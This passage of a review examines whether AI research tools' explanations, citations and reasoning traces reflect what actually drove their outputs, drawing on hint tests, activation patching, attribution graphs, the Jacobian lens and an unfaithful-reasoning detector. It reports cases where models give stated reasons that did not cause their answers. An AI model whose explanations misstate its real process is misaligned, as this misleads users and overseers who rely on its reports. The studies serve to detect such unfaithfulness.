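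Du and colleagues also applied their measure to a hint test. They gave a small Qwen model 100 accounts of real moral disputes in which most readers blamed the writer, and added a cue that the writer was not to blame. The model judged the writer not to blame in 95% of cases with the cue and 37% without it. The cue also reduced the share of traces with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. With the cue present, the answer was usually settled from the start, and no step in the trace changed it, including any that mentioned the cue. A trace can therefore pass the hint test by mentioning the cue in a sentence that had no measurable effect on the answer. Measurements inside the model would be needed to tell whether it had reached its decision before writing.

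### From exam questions to literature reviews

None of these experiments involved a literature review. Young used multiple-choice exams, Mayne and colleagues used rows from tables, and Du and colleagues used mostly maths. In all of them, the tester can tell at once whether the answer has changed. A summary of ten amlodipine trials has no single answer. A hint might make its wording slightly more favourable or move one trial to a footnote, and the tester would have to decide whether that counts as a change before checking whether the trace mentions it. Mayne and colleagues say that extending their measure to free text is still an open problem.

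Screening is a closer match, because the tool either includes a paper or excludes it. Elicit gives a reason for each exclusion, so a tester could show an observer one decision with its reason and ask what the tool will do with a similar trial. A similar trial is hard to find, because published trials usually differ in dose, length, setting and much else, whereas two patients in a table can differ in age alone. A tester could edit an abstract to change only the participants' age, though the result might be a trial that nobody would run. If Elicit's stated reason for excluding a trial was that its participants, who averaged 62, were too young, and it still excluded the trial after the tester changed the figure to 84, that reason could not have been the whole explanation.

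## Measurements inside the model

Editing an abstract can show whether a detail affects a tool's output, but not how the tool uses that detail. Researchers who have a model's weights can also change the numbers inside the model while it runs. In principle, this could show whether a tool's sentence about amlodipine came from the trial it cites or from the model's training data.

### Swapping values between two runs

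A language model passes text through a series of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for each fragment of a word. Components called attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, while others, called MLPs, work on one position at a time. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two slightly different inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. If it changes, the copied values help cause that behaviour.

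In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss of the University of Amsterdam used this method to study how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, decides whether to add a citation. They gave the model a question and a document, and told it to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. In the first run of one example, the document reads "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question asks for the capital of Uganda. The second run keeps the question but replaces the document with an unrelated sentence of the same structure. After the answer, the model should open a square bracket for a citation in the first run and write a full stop in the second.

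A model gives every possible next fragment a raw score before it picks one. If D is the score for the bracket minus the score for the full stop, the effect of copying values from the first run into the second is:

normalised score = (D after the patch − D with the irrelevant document) / (D with the relevant document − D with the irrelevant document)

Suppose D is 3 with the relevant document and −5 with the irrelevant one. If a patch raises it from −5 to −1, the normalised score is (−1 + 5) / (3 + 5) = 0.5, so the patch has restored half of the difference. The model would still write a full stop, because D remains negative. A score of 0 means the patch left D unchanged, and a score of 1 means it restored the preference completely. Researchers can also copy values in the opposite direction, from the irrelevant run into the relevant one, to find out which components are necessary for the citation.

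### Matching names

Whether Llama cites depends on more than one component. When van Dort and Heuss replaced the output of one attention head in the middle layers, more than 60% of the preference for citing disappeared. But restoring the right output of a single head usually brought back only 10–30% of that preference. Several conditions apparently have to hold at once, so a citation is easier to prevent than to induce.

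Copying the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question is identical in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model links the name in the document to the same name in the question and marks it as one that the document covers. They had expected the activations at the answer, "Kampala", to be critical too, as they should be for a faithful citation, but those were not among the most decisive. This suggests that the model may decide to cite by matching names, separately from working out the answer. That would also fit the planting tests, in which a few copied words drew citations to the wrong passage.

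However, the experiment's design made name matching easy to find. The irrelevant documents were randomly chosen sentences about other things, so the name alone was enough to tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones. A sentence such as "Uganda exports coffee" would have been a harder test, because it contains the name but not the answer. A doctor's search returns many papers like this, which mention amlodipine and older patients but report nothing about blood pressure. The model may use more than names when names aren't enough to identify the relevant documents.

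The finding about the answer is also hard to interpret, partly because patching reveals only what differs between two runs. If the model answers "Kampala" both times, as it can with a well-known fact, many of the activations at that word may be alike, so copying them would change little. Van Dort and Heuss also report that signals from earlier layers come together at the answer, and that a correct answer is necessary but not sufficient for a citation. They did not trace how the model produced the answer. Their claim that citing runs in parallel with answering is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but they have not shown that the two processes are separate.

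### Turning citations up and down

Van Dort and Heuss then tried to repair faulty citations by strengthening or weakening the components they had found. When they multiplied the outputs of the components that favour citing by 1.2, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had missed, with almost no effect on its answers. Multiplying the outputs of the necessary components by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. With so few cases, the true removal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 87%.

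These repairs confirm that the components help to cause citations. On the full set of questions, though, strengthening them increased citations to relevant documents and slightly increased citations to irrelevant ones, while weakening them reduced both. The components seem to control how readily the model cites a document, whether or not it used that document.

The same adjustment did little for questions that require several documents. On 6,808 such questions, it raised the share of answers that cited every required document and no others from 0.1% to 2.4%. Some of the remaining errors were only in format, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of a bracketed number. A literature review also draws on several documents, so it is closer to this test than to the one about Uganda.

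### How a model adds 36 and 59

Patching tests components one at a time or in groups. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried to trace whole chains of steps inside the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). The model's individual components are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million "features". Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The researchers then drew a graph of which features influenced which for a given prompt.

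For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these produced 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That explanation is arithmetically correct but doesn't match the steps in the graph. The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately, and took its explanations from those in its training text.

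The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in academic references. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995 partly by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A reader who saw the correct year would naturally assume the model had remembered or copied it.

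Another case suggests how a model comes to invent a reference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. When asked about a less familiar researcher, it declined to answer. The model seems to decline by default, unless features for familiar names suppress that response. Karpathy's name activated those features even though the model could not correctly identify his papers. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features strongly enough, the model also declined to answer about Karpathy.

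A model's stated reasons sometimes match its internal steps. Lindsey and colleagues told a model about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver tests, and asked it which other symptom to check. The model chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia had been active before it wrote the word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model chose loss of appetite instead, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts. In this textbook case, the diagnosis the model gave as its reason had influenced its choice.

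### Explanations of explanations

A graph of this kind is itself an explanation that needs checking. Rudin's objection to simpler imitations of a black box applies to the replacement model too. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing features in the original model. If suppressing the features for Texas stops the model from naming Austin as a state capital, the result supports the graph, because an imitation that works differently from the original model could fail this test.

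Passing such tests shows that a step matters, but not that the account is complete. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The cases they published come from those successes. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a different account of addition. They found that activations in three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and propose that the models add by manipulating these helices. Both accounts could be right, since the models differ, but a finding about addition in one model can't be assumed to hold in another.

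Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by training tiny models themselves. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained models on sums such as 2 × 9 − 19, each followed by a written step, 18 − 19, and an answer. They put random errors into some of the steps, then tested whether changing the written step changed a trained model's answer. It did when the training data contained few errors. Above a certain error rate, the models still wrote the step but mostly worked out the answer directly from the question. Errors in the written steps of training text may therefore teach a model to write steps it does not use, at least in models this small.

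### What a model can put into words

If a model's explanations come from only part of what goes on inside it, the next thing to find out is which part. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool for this, the Jacobian lens, and applied it mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations alters the model's final activations, at the current word and at later ones:

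J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

The average covers 1,000 samples of ordinary text. Multiplying the activations at a given point by J, then applying the model's usual last step for choosing words, gives a ranked list of words that those activations make the model more likely to write, now or later.

The lens can detect steps that the model never writes down. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the list, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the part of the activations that represents "spider" with the part for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 similar prompts with one unspoken step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. The lens had evidently found something the model uses, but it may have missed steps in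 the other 30%.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on explanations, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish, so the swap had changed what the model reported about the passage without changing what guided its writing.

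The part of the model that it can report on appears to be small. It holds around 25 words at a time and accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations. That percentage doesn't measure its importance, which depends on the task. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed its most active contents, the model could still extract an answer from a passage about as well as before, but its summaries became much worse. A research tool uses both skills. If it picks out quotations largely outside the reportable part, its explanation for choosing one might be based on little more than what would make a sensible reason.

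Suppression harmed the model's performance on maths problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered at once. This supports METR's comparison of a reasoning trace to a scratchpad, since the model seems to write down what it would otherwise have to hold internally.

In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single fragment in the model's vocabulary, and many drug names and technical terms take several fragments. Its results are also mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. The model may therefore be using information about amlodipine even if "amlodipine" does not appear in the list.

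### A detector for unfaithful reasoning

By October 2026, other researchers had used the lens to build a detector of unfaithful reasoning. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) feed a question and a finished reasoning trace into a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-4B. They divide the trace into fifths and apply the lens at each layer. Using pairs of traces that others had labelled faithful or unfaithful, they find the words whose representations best separate the two groups, such as "text", "provided" and "assess". A simple statistical classifier then labels new traces based on how strong these representations are and how they change over the trace.

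They report balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's accuracy on faithful traces and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 0.5. Across five data sets, the detector averaged 0.75 with Qwen and 0.74 with Llama. Small language models that judged the text alone averaged 0.58 and 0.50, though a stronger one might have done better. On biomedical questions, the closest of the five to the doctor's, the detector scored 0.64 and 0.62.

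To see what 0.64 would mean in use, suppose 20 of every 100 traces are unfaithful and the detector correctly classifies 64% of each kind. It would catch about 13 of the 20 unfaithful traces and wrongly flag about 29 of the 80 faithful ones, so fewer than a third of its warnings would be correct.

The detector also has a more basic problem, because the model it examines generally did not produce the trace. The traces came from a range of models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. When Llama processes a trace from Gemini, its activations show how Llama responds to the text, not what led Gemini to generate it. Examining a separate model makes the method usable on commercial products that show their traces, but it gives up the main advantage of looking inside a model.

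The labels in four of the five data sets are also questionable, because they rest on experts' judgements of which traces were faithful. The experts agreed closely with one another, but Jacovi and Goldberg warned that people cannot tell from reading an explanation whether it matches the model. A detector trained on such labels may learn to recognise what experts find suspicious. The fifth set's labels come from hint tests, which are a firmer basis, and the detector did best on that set, scoring 0.85 with Qwen and 0.88 with Llama.

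The detector also does not transfer well. When Wang, He and colleagues trained it on one kind of question and applied it unchanged to another, it kept 88–90% of its balanced accuracy. At that rate, a score of 0.72 would fall to about 0.64, and the detector would lose more than a third of its advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5. They recommend treating its output as a diagnostic aid and not as the truth about the model.

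### Access to the weights

None of these methods would be easy to apply to a literature review, even with full access. To patch the decision behind one citation, a researcher needs a second run that differs only in the feature under study. That is simple when the input is one sentence about Uganda, but a report on amlodipine may draw on 50 passages, several of which agree, and changing one can alter the wording long before the citation appears.

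Most people who build or use research tools do not have access to the model's internals. Anthropic can examine Claude because it owns the weights, but outsiders have to try its methods on open models instead. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, describes an attempt to reproduce a small example of the Jacobian lens in this way. Even the maker of a research tool may have access to the internals of only some of its models. Ai2 could patch the reranker in Scholar QA to study why one amlodipine trial ranked above another, but it could not patch Claude 3.7, which wrote the sentence about that trial.

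## Why a paper was recommended: evidence on ranking and its explanations

A doctor who wonders why a tool ranked one trial above another can see only the list of papers and perhaps a short label giving a reason for each. The information an accurate label would need to include depends on how the tool ranks papers, and tools do this in quite different ways.

### How tools choose papers

Some tools recommend papers that lie close together in the citation network. A user of Connected Papers picks one paper, and the tool looks for related ones through two kinds of link. *An Evaluation of Cutting-Edge AI Research Tools Using the REACT Framework* (Archambault and Rincón, 2024) describes both. Co-citation links papers that later papers cite together, and bibliographic coupling links papers that cite the same earlier work. The tool combines these into one measure of similarity, analyses about 50,000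 papers and displays the few dozen with the strongest connections. The doctor could check much of the evidence for such a recommendation by comparing reference lists. A trial published last month has references but no citations yet, so only bibliographic coupling can connect it to other papers.

Other tools compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for pieces of text. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

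cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of list a, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the doctor's question were (3, 4). A paper at (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and a paper at (5, 0) would score 15 / 25 = 0.6. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and usually no single one of them stands for age or blood pressure, so a score of 0.96 doesn't show what the two texts have in common. Some search methods can break a score down into the words that contributed to it. Tay believes Elicit uses one of these, called SPLADE, but he found no such breakdown in its interface.

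A tool can also give a language model the question and a paper, and ask it to judge whether the paper is relevant, often with a reason. The model writes a word or part of a word at a time, so a reason written after the verdict cannot have influenced the verdict, though it may describe what did. A reason written before the verdict can influence it, much as reasoning traces influenced the answers when Zaman and Srivastava swapped the traces between questions.

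Many products mix these methods. In 2024, according to Archambault and Rincón, ResearchRabbit used PubMed's search algorithms for medical topics and those of Semantic Scholar, a free academic search engine, for everything else. A doctor and a physicist could therefore use the same interface but get papers chosen by different methods.

### A label that names the wrong paper

Suppose a doctor uses a tool that recommends papers based on those its users have saved. The doctor has saved paper A, a trial of amlodipine in adults of all ages, and paper B, a review of high blood pressure in people over 80. The tool recommends a new trial of amlodipine in nursing homes, with the label "because you saved paper A". The label is plausible, since both trials test amlodipine.

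The new trial's cosine similarity is 0.70 to paper A and 0.88 to paper B, and the tool recommends anything that scores at least 0.75. The score might be the similarity to the nearest saved paper or the average similarity to all saved papers.

| Papers saved | Score by nearest paper | Score by average | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.88 | 0.79 | Yes |
| B only | 0.88 | 0.88 | Yes |
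| A only | 0.70 | 0.70 | No |

Removing paper B ends the recommendation but removing paper A does not, so the label is unfaithful. Perhaps the software that writes the labels names whichever paper the user saved last. If the doctor deleted paper A to get fewer recommendations like this, they would keep coming.

The table also shows that this test is limited, because the doctor sees only whether the trial is on the list and could not tell whether A lowered its score or made no difference. A makes no difference if the tool uses the nearest paper. If the tool uses the average, A lowers the score, so the label names a paper that counted against the recommendation.

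A label that names just one saved paper as the reason for a recommendation becomes harder to defend as the user saves more. *Artificial Intelligence for Literature Reviews* (Bolaños, Salatino and colleagues, 2024) describes how tools for screening papers usually work. The user marks some papers as relevant, and the tool trains a classifier on them, predicts which others are relevant and retrains as the user corrects it. After 40 such decisions, a recommendation may depend a little on all of them. The label "Because of your earlier choices" would be faithful, but it wouldn't help the doctor much.

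### What makers disclose

An outsider who knows the scoring rule can at least work out which labels are possible, but some makers give little or no information on their websites about how their tools work. *AI Transparency in Academic Search Systems* (Liu, Sullivan and Sinnamon, 2024) examined the websites of ten AI-enhanced search systems listed in university library guides. Five gave detailed information about how the systems worked, three gave partial information and two gave little or none.

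Disclosure does not prevent mistakes either. In *What Do We Actually Mean by “AI-Powered Search”?*, Tay (2026) noticed that some library guides listed Semantic Scholar as a "semantic" or "neural" search engine, although its main search still works largely by matching words. A user who trusted such a guide might conclude that a paper missing from the results was irrelevant, when it only used different words from the query.

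Elicit says its Systematic Review supports PRISMA 2020, a standard for reporting systematic reviews, and is "reproducible, traceable, and auditable at every step". If the tool records every paper it considered and every decision it made, a doctor can trace the result, but it may not be reproducible, because a second run might consider different papers.

Independent evaluators have begun to score tools on these points. *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision* (2026) includes a benchmark that credits literature tools for disclosing the databases they searched and the steps they took, and for listing excluded papers, possibly with reasons. But a tool can earn this credit just by having the feature, so a separate test is needed to check whether the reasons it lists are the real ones.

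### Searches that do not repeat

If the same question produces a different list each time, a label can at best explain one run. In Tay's informal tests, Primo Research Assistant and the Web of Science tool changed their queries about equally often, and Scopus AI did so more often than either.

Scopus AI has further sources of variation because it runs two searches at once, one with the generated query and one with embeddings. Searching millions of embeddings exactly would be slow, so many systems use approximate methods, which can return slightly different papers for the same question. Tay thinks Scopus AI then merges the two lists with something like reciprocal rank fusion, which usually gives a paper 1 / (60 + rank) points for each list it appears on. A paper ranked third on both lists would score 2/63, or about 0.032, and beat a paper ranked first on one list but missing from the other,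 which would score 1/61, or about 0.016. The top result may therefore be one that neither search ranked first, and the displayed query explains only part of its position.

*Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* reports a similar problem with chatbots, finding low consistency between the results that different users got. When McGill University tested Consensus, the answers varied on repeated tries, and the product's explanations sometimes conflicted with each other. Its "Consensus Meter", a coloured bar meant to show how many sources answer yes or no, often did not match the written summary beside it.

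Searches of ordinary databases are not perfectly repeatable either. *Irreproducibility in searches of scientific literature* compared identical searches run at the same time from different institutions. PubMed and Scopus returned consistent results, but results from Google Scholar and the main Web of Science collection varied substantially. For Web of Science, the likely cause was that institutions pay for different packages. A librarian can look up which package an institution has, but nobody can look up why an approximate search missed a paper on a given day.

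In *Better AI Search Rubrics*, Tay calls reproducibility crucial for a systematic review but much less important for an undergraduate essay on a familiar topic.

Variation between runs also makes a label harder to check. Suppose the doctor deletes paper B and the nursing home trial disappears. If the trial would have been missing from one run in five anyway, a single disappearance proves little. Chance is a poor explanation if the trial is missing from three runs in a row after the deletion, because three independent runs would all miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³).

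### Papers that never receive a reason

Elicit gives a reason for each paper it excludes at screening, but it screens only the papers its search has already selected. In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) measured the effect of this earlier selection. In February and March 2025, they gave Elicit the questions behind four published reviews, on vaping, physical activity, fertility treatment and breast reconstruction. For each question, Elicit selected 500 papers and screened them against criteria that Lau and Golder had matched to the original review.

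The original reviews included 195 publications, and Elicit missed 125 of them. It had screened and excluded 34 of these, and could show a reason for each. The other 91 were not among the 500 papers Elicit first selected for their question, so it gave no reason for leaving them out. Its explanations therefore covered about a quarter of the omissions. Semantic Scholar, the database Elicit searched, indexed 76 of the 91, so the opaque first selection accounted for most of the unexplained omissions. Lau and Golder judged that selection less transparent and less reproducible than an ordinary database search, though they don't report running it repeatedly to measure how much it varied.

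At the screening stage, the listed criteria did not always explain why Elicit included or excluded a paper. For the review on physical activity, the criteria required publication from 2015 onwards, yet nine of the 30 papers that Elicit accepted were older. Elicit combined the criteria into a weighted score, so a paper could fail one and still pass overall. In the review on breast reconstruction, Elicit excluded a study that met every criterion because it scored 4.8 and the cut-off, which Elicit had set automatically, required more than 4.8.

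Elicit now excludes any paper that fails even one criterion, which should prevent some of these mismatches. Even before this change, 42% of the papers it accepted were eligible on average, compared with only about 8% of the records that the original reviewers had to screen. It also found 11 eligible studies that the original searches had missed.

### Explaining a score after the fact

Developers who cannot read a ranking model directly can try to explain its scores from outside. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, come from research on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. To explain why a model classified a text as sports news, LIME deletes random words and fits a simple equation to the results, in which versions closer to the original text count more. Each word's weight in the equation measures its importance. ContextCite uses a similar method for sources. SHAP uses Shapley values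 to divide the credit for the output among the words.

To use either method on a ranking, a developer must first decide which number to explain. A word can affect a paper's relevance score, the obvious choice, without affecting its rank. Suppose the nursing home trial scores 0.82 and the next paper 0.70. Deleting "octogenarians" from the trial's abstract lowers its score to 0.74, more than deleting any other word does, but the trial still ranks first. If the next paper had scored 0.81, deleting a minor word that lowered the trial's score by only 0.02 would have changed the order. A label saying that the trial came first because it mentions octogenarians could therefore be wrong about the rank, even if the word contributed most to the score.

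The methods also often disagree with each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often seen them give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. These data scientists mostly compared the top few features, meaning the inputs that an explanation marks as most important. Krishna and colleagues turned this into a measure:

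feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

If LIME's top three words for the trial were "amlodipine", "octogenarians" and "pressure", and SHAP's were "amlodipine", "nursing" and "randomised", the feature agreement would be 1/3. A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts only features in the same position in both lists.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods that measure how a model's output responds to tiny changes in the input. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, they compared the 11 words each method ranked as most important. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so on average about one word, or none, held the same position in both lists. This measure is strict, since two lists of the same words shifted by one place would score zero, but the methods disagreed on the other measures too. On photographs,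 however, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a feature agreement of 0.95.

The explanation methods disagreed more on text than on tables with a handful of columns, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of features. If so, the methods might disagree widely about why an abstract ranked where it did, since an abstract can contain hundreds of words. But none of the models in the study ranked papers, and the news classifier was an older kind of network, so the result may not apply to research tools.

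A weight in LIME's equation and a Shapley value measure different things, so two methods can disagree without either being wrong. The disagreement becomes a problem when someone presents one explanation as the reason. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to people who worked with machine learning and asked how they resolved such conflicts. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

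*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them more often. If developers can adjust agreement this way, agreement is weak evidence that the methods have found what drives the model. A more direct check is to change the feature that an explanation names, rerun the whole ranking and see whether the recommended paper's position changes.

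### Fame and other influences

A label usually describes how a paper fits the question and seldom mentions that the paper is famous. Consensus, however, is designed to take citation counts into account when it ranks papers. Suppose two trials fit the doctor's question equally well, but one has 900 citations and comes third while the other has four and comes seventeenth. The label "Tested amlodipine in patients over 80" would be true of both, but it would not explain why one ranked higher.

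*Citation Recommendation* (2020), a survey, suggests that prominent papers may attract citations merely because they are prominent, and that a recommender could counter this by choosing the works that fit best. Language models seem to increase this advantage when they suggest papers from memory. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, compared the references that models generated with those in the original papers, and found a stronger preference for highly cited work. Their slides, *LLMs Amplify Matthew Effect* (2025), whose title refers to the tendency of well-known work to attract still more recognition, also show a preference for recent papers and for those with fewer authors and shorter titles.

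*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that the real papers suggested by ten models had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, compared with medians between 50 and 100 for the fields concerned. This comparison probably overstates the models' bias towards highly cited papers, since human authors also cite papers that are better known than the typical paper in their field.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Citing Less Critically* by giving models the same task as human authors. They took 1,746 papers from 2025 conferences on language processing, hid each sentence that contained a citation, and asked six models to write the missing sentence and name the same number of real papers. The papers the models chose were cited 1.3 to 4.5 times as often as those the human authors chose.

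The gap was larger where human authors disagreed with earlier work or contrasted it with their own, because they tended to cite newer and less famous papers there. If the same holds in medicine, a model would probably leave out a little-known trial that found no benefit from amlodipine. The models also wrote fewer critical sentences. About 19% of the human citations contrasted with the cited work, compared with 11–17% of the models'. The models replaced 12.5–31% of the original critical sentences with supportive ones.

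Liu and colleagues found that the models preferred older papers, whereas Algaba and colleagues found a preference for recent ones. The choice of test papers may explain part of this difference. Liu and colleagues used only papers that appeared after the models' training had ended. These papers often cited work only two or three years old, some of which the models could not have known.

Both studies asked models to name papers from memory, which also limits what the results show about research tools. Famous papers have an advantage in this task because the training text mentions them often. Liu and colleagues could count citations only for suggestions that matched a real record (39.5% of them for one model), and famous papers are probably easier to recall correctly. A tool that searches an index can find a trial that nobody has cited. Its model might still favour trials it recognises when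 it judges relevance, but neither study tested this. A toolmaker could test it by comparing the model's rankings with and without author names, journal and citation count.

If the model compares several papers at once, the order in which it receives them could also affect their ranking. The maker can test this by shuffling the same 20 abstracts and running the ranking several times for each order. If the nursing home trial regularly ranks third when its abstract comes first and eleventh when it comes last, its position in the input is part of the reason for its rank, even if the label beside it stays the same.

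## How researchers respond to explanations

How much harm an unfaithful label does depends on how people use it. It does little harm to a doctor who opens the paper and judges it for herself, but it can do much more if she believes the label and doesn't open the paper.

### What researchers say and what they click

Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, watched 15 researchers, mostly doctoral students, think aloud while using AI tools. The participants used ResearchRabbit to explore papers related to one they already had, then used Elicit to find more papers and judged its summaries. Nine were concerned about where the tools' information came from. One said he couldn't tell how a tool chose the papers it added after a search. Eight repeatedly checked details such as names, years and citations by hand,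 and ten used the tools only for low-stakes tasks, such as getting an overview of a field.

Participants also judged papers by their authors' reputations. When they didn't know the authors, they relied more on signs such as methods, citation counts and the journal. Reputation is a weak check on a tool that already favours famous work. If Consensus ranks an amlodipine trial highly partly because other papers cite it often, a doctor who looks up its citation count is only rechecking something the ranking already used.

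The participants knew they were being recorded, which may have made them more careful than usual. Both tools have also changed since the study, as Help Net Security's *AI prompt confidentiality and false citations worry researchers* points out.

Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, describes interviews with 17 scientists about what they would want to verify. Several said they checked generated answers against the original publications. Some worried that a tool might retrieve only studies that support a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 concludes that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for, and what information it accessed. A good search log could record what information the agent accessed, but it would not list papers that the search never found.

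Ai2 also has records of how people use its tools outside interviews. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 250,000 queries that people typed into Scholar QA and Paper Finder between February and August 2025. In Scholar QA, users clicked on citations to see the supporting excerpts 27% more often by their fourth query than on their first. In Paper Finder, they clicked through to papers 24% less often over the same period. Haddad and colleagues suggest that the list of results, which includes a generated note on each paper's relevance, gave experienced users enough information. If so, these users came to rely more on the tool's explanation of why a paper mattered.

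Both figures are relative changes, so a rise of 27% could mean that users went from checking 10 reports in every 100 to about 13. A click also doesn't show that the user compared the excerpt with the claim. The median Scholar QA session lasted eight minutes, and the tool typically took about two minutes to write a report, so many users had little time to check its citations.

### Trust and appropriate reliance

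An explanation may make people trust a tool more without helping them judge its answers. To test this, experimenters show participants right and wrong answers, with and without explanations, and count how often they accept each kind. If the explanations help, participants should accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, a pattern researchers call appropriate reliance. If participants accept more of both, the explanations have only made the tool more persuasive.

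A study that measures only trust cannot distinguish these outcomes. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 members of the public ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with no citations, one or five, depending on the participant's group. The average rating was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for those with one and 8.17 for those with five.

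None of these citations was faithful, because ChatGPT wrote each answer first and the researchers' software then searched Google for pages that matched it. In some groups, the software replaced these citations with random ones taken from other people's questions. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.394 points and that random ones raised it by 0.268 points less. The gain from random citations was therefore only about 0.13 points, which could easily be chance. This makes the paper's claim that even random citations increase trust less secure than it sounds.

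The penalty for random citations is puzzling because participants rarely checked the citations. Each one appeared as a number in brackets, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over it. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. For the other answers, they had no way to tell a random citation from a relevant one, so part of the penalty may reflect differences between the people in each group. Participants who looked gave lower ratings, but they may have looked because they already had doubts. Those who looked at a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

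Longer explanations also increase people's confidence in a model's answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 participants to estimate the chance that a model's answers to exam and trivia questions were correct. In one set of experiments, 179 of them saw a long explanation, a short one or a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the bare statements had about nine.

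Steyvers and colleagues found that participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which answers were right. The researchers took every pair of one right and one wrong answer and counted how often a participant rated the right one higher. Participants averaged 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, where guessing would give 0.5.

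The probability that each model assigned to its own answer was a better guide to whether the answer was right than the model's explanation was. Steyvers and colleagues found that these probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, while participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6. Participants were better at judging the answers when the wording matched the model's probability, so that "I am not sure" came with answers the model was likely to get wrong. However, this did not improve their own answers to the exam questions, probably because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A heart specialist might do better if a tool showed that its answer about amlodipine was uncertain.

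### Explanations compared with sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from an imaginary model called Theta before giving their own. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often participants chose the same answer as Theta.

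| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
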